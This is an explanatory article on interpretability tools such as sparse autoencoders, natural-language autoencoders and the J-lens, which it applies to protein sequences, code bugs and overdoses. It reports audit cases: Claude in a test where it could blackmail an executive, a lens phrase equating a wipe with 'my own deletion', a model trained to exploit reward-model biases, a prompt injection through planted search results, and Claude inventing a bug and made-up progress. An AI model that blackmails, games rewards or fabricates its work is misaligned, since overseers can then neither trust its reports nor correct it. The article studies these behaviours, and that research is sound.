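Probes can detect properties that the J-lens misses, but only properties that someone thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a difference-of-means probe for verb tense with its J-space component removed. Real past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

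### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It takes in hidden states from a large body of text, over a billion examples by Abdelwahab and colleagues' count, and learns to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions. In its standard form, it first computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the state from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

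ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$, the decoder matrix, is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises every unit of feature strength, so the network learns to describe each state with few active features, even though its dictionary may hold a million features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

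The penalty can favour features that the model does not use. Suppose that cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 usually occur together, giving the state (2.6, 0.8). Describing this state with the two separate features has a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3. A single "happy cat" feature in the direction of (2.6, 0.8) rebuilds the state equally well with a penalty of only 2.72, the length of that vector. The penalty therefore pushes an SAE trained on such text towards the merged feature, even if the rest of the model treats cats and happiness separately.

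SAE features also have no names, so a person or a language model labels each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active and guessing what they have in common. The obvious guess can be wrong. In an example from the J-lens research, one feature in Claude is active on hoax and April Fools' science papers. The passages on which it was most active were about neutron capture by bismuth-209, a graph-algorithms conference in Tallinn and a measurement of the Hubble constant, which suggests a label such as "technical exposition". But the J-lens readout for the feature's direction included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

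The feature was also active on a test scenario in which Claude, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of runs in which Claude remarked that the scenario was a test from 28 of 50 to 10. This supports the second label, because there is no obvious reason why a feature for technical prose would affect such remarks. Top examples show where a feature is active, but those passages can share several properties.

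### Most SAE features lie outside the J-space

Applying the J-lens to feature directions also shows how much of an SAE's dictionary the lens can read. For each feature, the J-lens researchers scored every token in the vocabulary. They measured how sharply the scores peaked by calculating excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when a few tokens score far above the rest. A high value means the feature points towards a small number of J-lens vectors.

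A feature for numeric constraints had a value of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages, and the feature was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". A feature for the loop variable in code that counts down had a value of 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation had 0.5. The top tokens for such features were unrelated to what the features appeared to represent.

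After excluding sharply peaked features that only push the model towards its next token, the researchers found that the share of dictionary features in the J-space reached at most about 15%. The rest mostly handled syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. The exact share depends on the threshold, and a single SAE feature can combine content from inside and outside the J-space. The countdown feature suggests that some progress tracking may be part of this bookkeeping. If so, a J-lens readout could lack "halfway" or "done" even while the model is still tracking its progress.

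### Natural-language autoencoders

Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), argues for readings in ordinary text partly because SAE outputs are hard to interpret. Like an SAE, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) compresses a hidden state and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs from two copies of the model under study.

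The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector. At one place in the prompt, the hidden state, rescaled to a suitable length, takes the place of a token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes a few short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one the state came from. It sees the text and nothing else, and a learned linear map with a bias turns its last vector into an estimate of the original state. If $z$ is the text and $R(z)$ the estimate, training minimises the average of

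$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns this by regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to good reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty during training discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. After training on the summaries, the descriptions accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states, and full training raised this to 60 to 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the meaning of the text rather than in a private code.

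Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its state at the line break mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two estimates to the model's state. When this addition was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time and some lines came out mangled.

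The same descriptions contained invented details, such as an introductory line that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such errors more widely by extracting claims about the input from descriptions of ordinary text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about particular names or quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

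The objective plausibly explains the false details, because a false detail can evoke the right theme and so help the reconstructor produce the right vector. In line with this, deleting false but related claims damaged the reconstructions more than deleting unrelated ones, and deleting true claims damaged them most. These differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims. Repetition is a more practical guide, since claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

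All of these checks concern the content of the text, which anyone can look up. There is no similar reference for checking claims about what the model is thinking. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may infer something from the hidden state that the original model never worked out.

### The template lens and the oracle lens

The J-lens avoids this kind of invention, but it shows only the first piece of longer words, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis" and "black" for "blackmail". Measuring a nudge's effect on the whole word is not straightforward, because the model scores the second piece only after the first has been written.

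The template lens instead uses the hidden states that occur when the model is about to write a word. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue, without using the word in them. The J-lens researchers averaged the states at the ends of these passages and computed a vector for the word $w$:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

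Here $\mu_w$ is the average for the word, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, a table of how the entries of the state vary together. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable. The formula takes the difference of means and gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot anyway, much as the trained probe cancelled "happy". If hidden states were Gaussian, the result would roughly equal a J-lens vector, by Stein's theorem.

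To compare the two lenses, the researchers used 126 prompts that require an intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The J-lens usually ranked one-token concepts in its top ten, but its success fell sharply for longer ones, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping one concept for another showed the same pattern across 112 pairs. For example, swapping the template vectors for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the names did not.

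For one-token concepts, neither lens has a clear advantage. On these prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at readings and somewhat better at swaps, but these results were reversed on an earlier set of 50 prompts.

The template lens has some of the tuned lens's weaknesses, because it also detects whatever predicts the output. It sometimes shows the final answer in early layers, before the intermediate steps. In the last layer, its top ten words included the next word only 67% of the time. A few words also appeared in a large share of transcripts for no evident reason, and the researchers removed them. Each word requires a few hundred passes through the model, so the full list requires millions. The lens cannot show words that are not on the list.

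The oracle lens removes the need for a list. One auxiliary model is trained to produce a template vector for any phrase. A second, the oracle, is trained to propose phrases whose template vectors can be combined, using no negative weights, into a sum as close as possible to the hidden state. The researchers built the lens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and typically used ten phrases of four tokens each, though phrases of 16 tokens were also informative. For an email from the blackmail scenario, the oracle's phrases include "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and".

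At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the coming text, but at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they are often comments on the situation. For example, at the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system will be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers had the model continue from that position, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

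The researchers suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer invented details than an NLA, though they did not measure this. An NLA's reconstructor is trained together with the verbaliser and can adapt to details the verbaliser invents, whereas the oracle lens's reconstructor is fixed and can only add its vectors together. The oracle lens explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that gives every direction equal weight, so this figure is not directly comparable with the NLA's 60 to 80%.

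### How the methods compare in practice

The J-lens paper tested how useful three of these readings are to an AI agent investigating a model's behaviour. The agent received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented while producing them. The transcripts included the rhyming couplet, the blackmail scenario and a sum for which the model silently corrected a faulty calculator. At any token, the agent could ask for an SAE reading, an NLA reading or the top 25 J-lens tokens at one layer. A language model then marked the agent's verdict on each claim out of ten, with half the marks for the answer and half for the evidence.

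The agent did modestly better with the J-lens than with the sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well with the J-lens as with the NLA on four of the six transcripts. The NLA had a built-in advantage because the accepted answers came from the NLA study.

The agent with the J-lens did worse on the other two transcripts. In one, Claude gave an even number when asked for an odd one, because its instructions included a reward for even numbers. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". A list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, and the agent judged this one too ambiguous to establish that the model suspected a test. The agent scored 4.5, compared with 10.0 for the NLA.

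In the other case, Claude answered an English message in Russian. The NLA indicated that Claude took the user to be Russian before the first obvious cue, the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing Russian that early, and the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. Some independent evidence supports the NLA here. Claude still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and they later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

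Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden aim. It tried to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An agent with an NLA could identify this aim without access to the training data, but SAEs gave no reliable benefit. They had features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

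Neither tool's training text mentioned that idea, but the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained knowledge of the idea. That knowledge helps an auditor but makes it harder to tell whether a description reflects the hidden state or what the verbaliser had already learned.

The table sets out what each method requires and how it most often misleads.

| Method | Cost | Supervision | Output | Typical error |
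|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or difference of means | Low once the examples exist | Labelled examples for each concept | One score per state | Responds to something correlated with the concept, such as vocabulary |
| Sparse autoencoder | High; a new dictionary for each model | None in training; labels added later | Strengths of a few features | Wrong label, merged concepts or no feature for the concept |
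| Natural-language autoencoder | Very high; two language models to train and about 500 tokens per reading | Written summaries to start, then none | A few short passages | Invented details |
| J-lens | Low; one matrix per layer | None | Ranked list of tokens | Misses or fragments concepts without a one-token name |
| Template lens | Moderate; a few hundred passes per word | A word list and example passages | Ranked list of words | Shows the answer too early |
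| Oracle lens | Very high; two extra models on top of the templates | Template vectors | Short phrases | Leaves most of the state unexplained |

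## How a protein is recognised from its amino-acid letters

The Anthropic researchers applied the J-lens, the logit lens, the tuned lens and the oracle lens to the same jellyfish protein. It is green fluorescent protein (GFP), which biologists attach to other proteins as a glowing label. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of capital letters, one for each of the 20 standard amino acids. They call each place in the chain a residue. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers put a short question in front of the first 30 of GFP's 238 residues:

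> What is this? MSKGEELFTGVVPILVELDGDVNGHKFSVS

### One protein under four lenses

In the middle layers, the J-lens readout included "protein", "fluor" (the first token of "fluorescent") and "green". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this as the model identifying the protein's biological function from its raw sequence.

The prompt contains none of these words, but Claude would write all three in a correct answer. They are therefore more like a planned rhyme word than like "spider", which never appears in the answer about legs.

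The logit lens gave mostly noise at every layer on this prompt, though it found "Mars" in the upper layers on the question about the red planet. The difference likely arises because the model must answer the Mars question in the next token, so the upper layers are already putting the concept into a form that the unembedding can read. Inside the protein, the next token is another piece of the sequence, and the answer comes only after the last letter, so "protein" can stay in a form that the unembedding alone does not turn into a word. The J-lens corrects for what later layers do to a direction and also counts effects on later positions.

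The tuned lens showed predictions for the protein's next letter, as expected, since it is trained to match the model's next-token prediction. The next letter is usually hard to predict unless the model has memorised the protein. If the predicted letters were correct, they would themselves be a sign that the model has memorised this one.

The oracle lens suggests how few letters a model might need to recognise a protein. The researchers applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5 at layer 67, on the token "ft" inside the GFP sequence. This is one of their nine examples in which the lens's phrases name content that the text does not spell out. F comes directly before T only once in GFP, at residues 8 and 9. The model can't attend to later positions, so anything the phrases identify about the protein has to come from the question and the letters MSKGEELFT.

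Nine letters are enough to identify one protein. Almost every protein sequence starts with M, which leaves eight informative letters and $20^8$ (about 26 billion) possible combinations. If letters were random and equally common, a database of 250 million sequences would contain about 0.01 chance matches with GFP's first nine letters. Real sequences are not random, and related proteins often start alike, but a model that has memorised GFP's opening has ample information to recognise the protein. The same nine letters, out of GFP's 238, are much less useful for working out how the protein folds or what it does.

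### Recalling a name or inferring a function

A model could produce this readout from memory if its training data included the same letters next to the protein's name. It could also infer the protein's function from the letters, without having seen this protein before.

The prompt doesn't contain enough of the sequence to establish that the protein is green. GFP's light comes from residues 65 to 67, which react with each other once the protein has folded, and the prompt stops at residue 30. Replacing residue 66 changes the colour of the light, and engineered versions of GFP that glow blue or yellow can begin with exactly these 30 letters. Claude must therefore be relying on an association between this opening and the protein best known for it.

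Fluorescent proteins from different animals share some patterns of residues, and a model might have learned these patterns along with the family's most common colour. It would then recognise relatives of GFP that it had never seen, which is a weaker kind of inference than working out their colour from the chemistry.

The readout of "green", "fluor" and "protein" also closely matches the name "green fluorescent protein", with the middle word cut short because the J-lens can list only single tokens. A model that had retrieved only the name could give this readout. The protein is named after what it does, so a protein whose name does not describe its function, such as insulin, would be a better test of whether the hidden state also represents function.

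Neuronpedia lists a feature in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, whose direction raises the scores of "GFP", "green" and "fluorescent" the most. An automatic label describes it as a feature for gene or protein names and related markers in biology papers. The feature shows how a model could produce "green" together with the protein's name without analysing the letters any further, but it doesn't show whether Gemma recognises the raw sequence.

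"Protein" is easier to explain than the other two words. A long run of capitals that uses only the amino-acid alphabet looks like a protein whatever its order, and a model can detect that without identifying the specific protein. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and found a DNA feature that was active on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. A one-layer model can do very little computation, so recognising the kind of sequence is evidently easy.

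### Which controls would decide between them

Several changes to the prompt would help to separate these explanations, and they make different predictions for "green" and "fluor" than for "protein".

| Change to the prompt | Expected if the model recalls a known sequence | Expected if the model infers function from residues |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the 30 letters | "Protein" stays, "fluor" and "green" disappear | The same |
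| Use a distant relative of GFP | "Fluor" disappears unless the relative is also well known | "Fluor" stays, perhaps with another colour |
| Use an obscure natural protein | No word for its function | A word for its function |
| Use an invented protein with a known function | No word for its function | A word for its function |
| Give the whole protein and change a residue needed for its function | Little or no change | The word for the function weakens or disappears |

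Shuffling the amino-acid letters would show whether the model is responding to more than the general look of the string, but it would not distinguish recall from inference, because both depend on the order of the letters. Testing distant relatives of GFP would be more informative. Many coral proteins fold into the same barrel shape as GFP but glow red, so a readout of "fluor" and "red" for a little-known coral protein would be hard to explain by memory of the jellyfish sequence.

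Removing "What is this?" would test whether Claude represents the protein's name only when it has to report it. Another experiment with the J-lens makes this likely. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for that word, the model correctly gave "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When they asked for its part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The protein prompt asks for a name, which may make Claude more likely to represent one.

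The Anthropic paper presents GFP as an illustration, not a systematic test. Independent work has mostly covered the paper's other examples. *JLence*, a reimplementation of the J-lens for four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, includes a question about the Eiffel Tower and swaps between countries, but its listed experiments do not include a protein. With the ready-made lenses on Neuronpedia, anyone could run all of the controls on open models, up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. However, a blank readout from one of these models would be hard to interpret unless the model could identify GFP when asked.

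### Shuffled, obscure and altered proteins

Researchers have run several of these controls on language models' answers rather than their hidden states. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave models amino-acid letters and no tools. They tested Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

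In one task, Mungall and Joachimiak asked the models to name the domains in a protein. A domain is a section that folds and often works as a unit, and the database Pfam sorts domains into families. The test used 45 proteins sampled from bacteria and archaea and 15 from obscure families of unknown function. The researchers also gave the models a shuffled version of each sequence. The second task was about catalytic residues, which an enzyme needs to speed up its reaction. The researchers changed one of these residues in each of 60 sequences, then asked the models whether the enzyme was still active and which catalytic residues it had lost.

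| Result | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled proteins given a correct family, of 45 | 39 | 35 | 20 | 7 |
| Obscure proteins given the correct family, of 15 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled sequences given any domain, of 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Changed catalytic residues reported, of 60 | 57 | 47 | 47 | 21 |

The three newer models almost never named a domain in a shuffled sequence, so they were not guessing only from the mix of letters. But they predicted that 12 to 15 of the shuffled proteins had a segment that crosses a cell membrane. These predictions may be correct, because shuffling keeps the mix of letters and can leave a water-repelling stretch like those found in membranes.

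The obscure families are a harder test of recall, but names and sequences from these families are in public databases, so a model may have seen them in training. Another test used recently released protein structures. For 12 proteins, no structure of a similar protein had been released before June 2026. Fable 5.2 still predicted the local shape of the chain correctly at 76% of residues, compared with 57% for the best single guess used for every residue. It also named pairs of residues that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein, and 37% of those pairs were correct, compared with 2% expected by chance. The sequences could have been public for years, but the structures were probably released after the model was trained, in which case it could not have copied the answers from them. This is uncertain because Mungall and Joachimiak did not establish the models' training cutoffs.

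The altered enzymes give the best evidence that a language model can read individual amino acids. Each altered sequence differs from the original by one letter, so a model that only recognises the protein should give the same answer for both. Many of the enzymes were kinases, which attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon classified all 20 unaltered kinases as active. When the researchers replaced an aspartate (D) that the reaction depends on, the three models classified none of the altered versions as active.

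A model could also get this right by memorising the original sequence and rejecting any change to it. The researchers tested this with decoys, in which the same type of change fell on a residue with no known function. Both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 called all 58 decoys active. Of the 58 proteins with a change at a catalytic residue, Fable 5.2 called only 3 active and Opus 5.5 only 8, so the models were responding to where the change was. The decoys also control for the way a one-letter change can alter how the sequence splits into tokens.

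This ability still depends on learned knowledge about protein families. Kinases have a conserved motif, HRD, whose last letter is the catalytic aspartate, and a model that knows the motif can check whether the D is there. When a substitution removed the catalytic glutamate at position 318 of another enzyme, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 took the glutamate next to it for the catalytic one and called the enzyme active. They were looking for a residue that fitted the family's pattern, and the neighbouring glutamate fitted well enough.

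It is easier to tell whether a model is recalling a database entry or reading the sequence when the two disagree. The Swiss-Prot database lists the worm protein kin-32 as an inactive kinase because an experiment in mouse cells found no activity. The three newer models classified it as active and cited its intact motifs, so they were not repeating the database label. For another protein, YrfG, the UniProt database lists the catalytic residue at position 9, but the same three models chose position 16. The researchers compared YrfG with seven related proteins whose catalytic residue has experimental support, and in all seven that residue corresponds to position 16 in YrfG.

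In other cases the models relied on memory. The researchers gave them 20 proteins that Swiss-Prot names as inactive kinases, and the three newer models agreed with the database on 18 or 19. But in nearly all of these answers, the model's name for the protein already included "inactive" or "pseudokinase" (a kinase that has lost its activity), so Mungall and Joachimiak regard this set as mostly a test of recall. Published experiments had found activity in two of the 20, but all four models called both inactive.

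In a test by Tu and Chen, which Mungall and Joachimiak summarise, models had to predict the next amino acid in proteins from little-studied families, but did not have to name anything. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were right much more often on real sequences than on shuffled ones, and performed comparably to models trained specifically on proteins. Earlier Claude models had a smaller advantage on real sequences, and models from other companies had little or none.

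These results make it plausible that the newest models can infer a protein's identity from its sequence, but they do not make it more likely that Sonnet 4.5 identified GFP this way. Opus 4.6, a newer model, could name a correct family for only 7 of the 45 sampled proteins and reported domains in nearly half of the shuffled sequences. If Opus 4.6 could barely identify unfamiliar proteins, Sonnet 4.5 probably recognised GFP because it is famous.

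The answers also don't show what happens in the hidden states, because a model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Of the 20 kinases without the catalytic aspartate, Opus 4.6 called 2 active at high reasoning effort and 18 active at low effort. At low effort, it also reported no missing residues. The model may have needed written steps to recognise the loss, in which case a lens applied while it was reading the sequence might not have found any sign of this.

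### Models that have no words

Protein language models are transformers trained only on amino-acid sequences. ESM-2, one of the most widely studied, learned to fill in hidden amino acids in natural proteins. Its vocabulary consists of amino-acid letters and a few technical symbols, so a J-lens for ESM-2 could never list words such as "kinase" or "fluorescent". Researchers have to find features by other means and name them themselves.

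*InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2's hidden states and compared the resulting features with biologists' existing annotations, such as binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. A feature matches an annotation if it is active on the annotated residues and inactive elsewhere. Up to 2,548 features in a layer corresponded strongly to known concepts, covering up to 143 concepts. As superposition predicts, ESM-2's individual neurons had fewer matches, at most 46 in a layer, covering 15 concepts.

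Gujral and colleagues took the same approach in a 2025 study. According to MIT News, they expanded a representation of 480 neurons into 20,000 nodes and used Claude to analyse the result. *InterPLM* also uses a language model to describe features that match no existing annotation.

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) found a feature in layer 3 of ESM-2 that is most active on HRD, the same kinase motif that mattered in the tests of Claude and Gemini. ESM-2 has never seen the word "kinase", so it must have learned the motif from the sequences alone. A general language model could have learned HRD the same way, or from a textbook that says kinases have it. We cannot tell which from its answers, and this is one reason protein-only models are a useful comparison.

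Finding such a feature doesn't show that the model depends on it. Some evidence comes from an experiment on two proteins, in which a protein language model could still predict which residues touch each other after researchers removed all but about 0.02% of its combinations of feature and position. Features for short motifs in the early layers switched on features for whole domains and families in the later ones, and blocking the motif features weakened the domain features. This is a mechanism for recognising a protein from part of its sequence. If general language models work in a similar way, the start of GFP could act as the motif that triggers the rest of what the model has learned about the protein.

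*InterPLM* also reports that its features can steer ESM-2's generated sequences towards a chosen property. Successful steering does not show that the human name for a feature is right. For example, a feature that makes the model generate more glycine could be named after any glycine-rich structure.

Slopes are useful in protein models too, even though they can't produce words. To predict which residues touch, researchers calculate how the model's prediction for amino acid $b$ at position $j$ changes when they put amino acid $a$ at position $i$. This gives a 20-by-20 grid of numbers for each pair of positions. After centring the numbers and averaging the two directions, they reduce each grid to a single strength $S_{ij}$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Some positions affect everything, so a final step subtracts the strength expected from the two positions' averages:

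$$C_{ij} = S_{ij} - \frac{\bar S_i\,\bar S_j}{\bar S}$$

Here $\bar S_i$ and $\bar S_j$ are the average strengths for the two positions, and $\bar S$ is the average over all pairs. If two positions have averages of 0.4 and 0.3, and the overall average is 0.2, the expected strength is 0.6. A measured strength of 0.9 then gives a corrected score of 0.3, which suggests a contact, whereas 0.6 gives a corrected score of zero.

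The J-lens averages slopes over many texts, but the contact method does not, because it is used to find relationships specific to one protein. Neither method requires anyone to choose a concept in advance, but the contact map shows only the shape of a molecule, without any words describing what the molecule does.

### When the pattern is already in the input

A feature can match an annotation very well without the model having worked out anything about the protein. The simplest cause is that some annotations occur only on particular amino acids. In its most familiar form, glycosylation, the attachment of sugars to a protein, happens at asparagine (N). Suppose that a protein has 100 residues, of which five are asparagines and two of those carry sugars. A feature that is equally active on every N and inactive on everything else knows nothing about sugars. But it looks like an excellent detector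 on a common measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen site scores higher than a randomly chosen other residue, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{95 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3}{98} \approx 0.98$$

Of the 98 residues without sugars, 95 score lower than the sites and three tie with them. Among only the five asparagines, all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

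*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) examined features in ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. The feature with the best raw score for glycosylation reached 0.950, but it mostly responded to one amino acid, and its score fell to 0.563 when the amino-acid type was held fixed. The researchers then selected for this controlled score and found a feature that reached 0.782, so the program does represent something about glycosylation sites beyond the amino acid's identity. The same procedure gave 0.974 for active sites and 0.924 for metal-binding sites.

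A residue's position in the protein, like its amino-acid letter, can produce false matches. The same researchers ranked residues only by their distance from the centre of the protein, and this identified catalytic sites with an AUROC of 0.82. A feature for "near the centre" could therefore easily be mistaken for a feature for catalysis. The many matches in *InterPLM* are good evidence that ESM-2's features are more orderly than its neurons, but how much we can learn about biology from each match depends on what simpler explanation could account for it.

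A model may also do well on natural proteins by relying on their resemblance to each other. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) tests for this by renaming the amino acids while preserving all the statistical relationships between positions. Older methods predict contacts from these relationships. If two positions tend to change together across a family, the residues are probably in contact, whatever letters stand for them. The protein language models no longer predicted contacts well after the renaming, so they had been relying on familiar sequences and not only on the relationships. A high score on natural proteins can't reveal this, because natural proteins always use the familiar letters.

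A similar problem arises when a model receives a sequence together with text. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) tested BioReason, which passes the output of a DNA model to a language model, on 1,449 questions about disease. Its accuracy was 0.847 with both the real DNA and a version with the letters shuffled. For a version of BioReason without reinforcement learning, shuffling lowered accuracy only from 0.823 to 0.814. Shuffling had destroyed the order of the DNA and the position of the mutation in question, so the correct answers must have come mainly from the accompanying text or the model's general expectations.

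## Bugs, faces, dangers and tests recognised without being named

Claude may have recognised the jellyfish protein because its sequence is famous. Memorisation is a less likely explanation when a model detects a bug in a short function, or an overdose that a user mentions in passing, because that exact text was probably not in its training data. In these cases the readout contains a judgement that the text does not state, such as "ERROR" or "dangerous".

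### A bug and a face

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the J-lens readout includes "ERROR". Anthropic notes that this assessment appears nowhere in the text.

The oracle lens can show what is wrong with code in more detail than one word does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of a function that deletes entries from a Python dictionary while looping over it. At the indentation before "return", after Claude Haiku 4.5 has read the loop, the lens produces phrases that include "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". When the researchers had the model continue from there, it wrote only "return d".

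The first phrase describes the mistake correctly. The second has roughly the right message but the wrong error type, because Python raises a RuntimeError here. Either the model represents only roughly how the code will fail, or the lens added the error type itself.

"ERROR" is weaker evidence than these phrases because the word is common in code and log files, so a lens might also show it for working code. Running the lens on the same function with the bug fixed, for example by looping over a copy of the keys, would test this.

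In another example, Claude reads a face drawn with punctuation. MIT Technology Review reports the readouts as "eye" at the "o", "nose" and "face" at the "^", and "smile" at the dash. Each of these characters has other uses, so the model must be relying on their arrangement. It reads the drawing row by row as a single sequence, so at the "o" it cannot yet attend to the nose or mouth below. "Eye" must therefore come from the start of the drawing and any text before it.

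The logit lens returned mostly noise on this prompt, and the tuned lens predicted whitespace, which is often the next token in such a drawing.

Earlier Anthropic research, which the software developer Willison quotes in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, found a feature that was active on eyes in punctuation faces, SVG code (a text format for drawings) and prose in several languages. A circle in SVG code activated "eye" features only when it was part of a larger structure that activated "face" features. This dependence on context is what one would expect if the model recognises the face and not just the character.

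### Planted search results

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and it chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models.

At a position inside these results, the top of the J-lens readout was mostly "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". A prompt injection is text planted in outside material, such as a web page, to manipulate the model that reads it. Claude's reply ignored the results and reported invented progress in interpretability. When the user asked whether Claude had seen the results, the readout at the question mark included "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure".

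The Anthropic researchers conclude that Claude left out the results because it had identified them as an injection. They report no ablation or swap for this case, so the readout is better evidence that Claude recognised an injection than that this recognition caused the omission.

The word "fake" would be hard to interpret on its own. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert an invented one. "Fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. There it seems to describe what the model was about to do, whereas in the search case it seems to describe what the model was reading. A ranked list does not show which of these a word describes, and Claude was also about to make something up in the search case. But "injection", "prompt" and "poison" fit planted text much better than a planned invention,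 so the researchers' reading is still the most plausible.

### The same sentence with two doses

The painkiller example compares two versions of a message in which a user reports having taken Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and says "all my pain is gone". The dose is 1,000 mg in one version, which is standard, and 8,000 mg in the other, which is a dangerous overdose. The researchers applied the J-lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, and looked at the top five words at layer 58.

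They did this for a production Claude model and for its base model, which has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches the base model to behave as the assistant.

| Dose | Words in the post-trained model's readout | Words in the base model's readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| 8,000 mg | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

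The user's sentence sounds like good news in both versions. Only the dose differs, so the change from "safe" to "unsafe" must come from the number earlier in the message. The word "maximum" may mean that the model is comparing the dose with a limit it has learned. The usual adult limits are 1,000 mg for a single dose and 4,000 mg per day.

A simpler possibility is that the post-trained model reacts to any large number of milligrams. The same sentence with 8,000 mg of sugar, about two teaspoons, would test this. If the readout still included "dangerous", the model would not be judging the drug and the dose together.

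A sensible reply to the 8,000 mg message would warn the user, so the danger is not strictly an unwritten concept. The assessment does, however, appear strikingly early.

The oracle lens gives a similar but more ambiguous result. At "Can", the first word of the user's follow-up request, its phrases for Claude Haiku 4.5 included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!" The researchers treat both as recognition of the overdose. But "this dosage be toxic" also completes a question that starts with "Can", so it could be a prediction of the user's question. In that case, the model would still be drawing on knowledge of the dose, but it would be attributing the worry to the user.

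### Reactions that appear before the reply

To test whether the early reaction occurred in more than one case, the Anthropic researchers wrote three small sets of prompts. For each prompt, they fixed a short list of words for a reaction, none of which appeared in the prompt.

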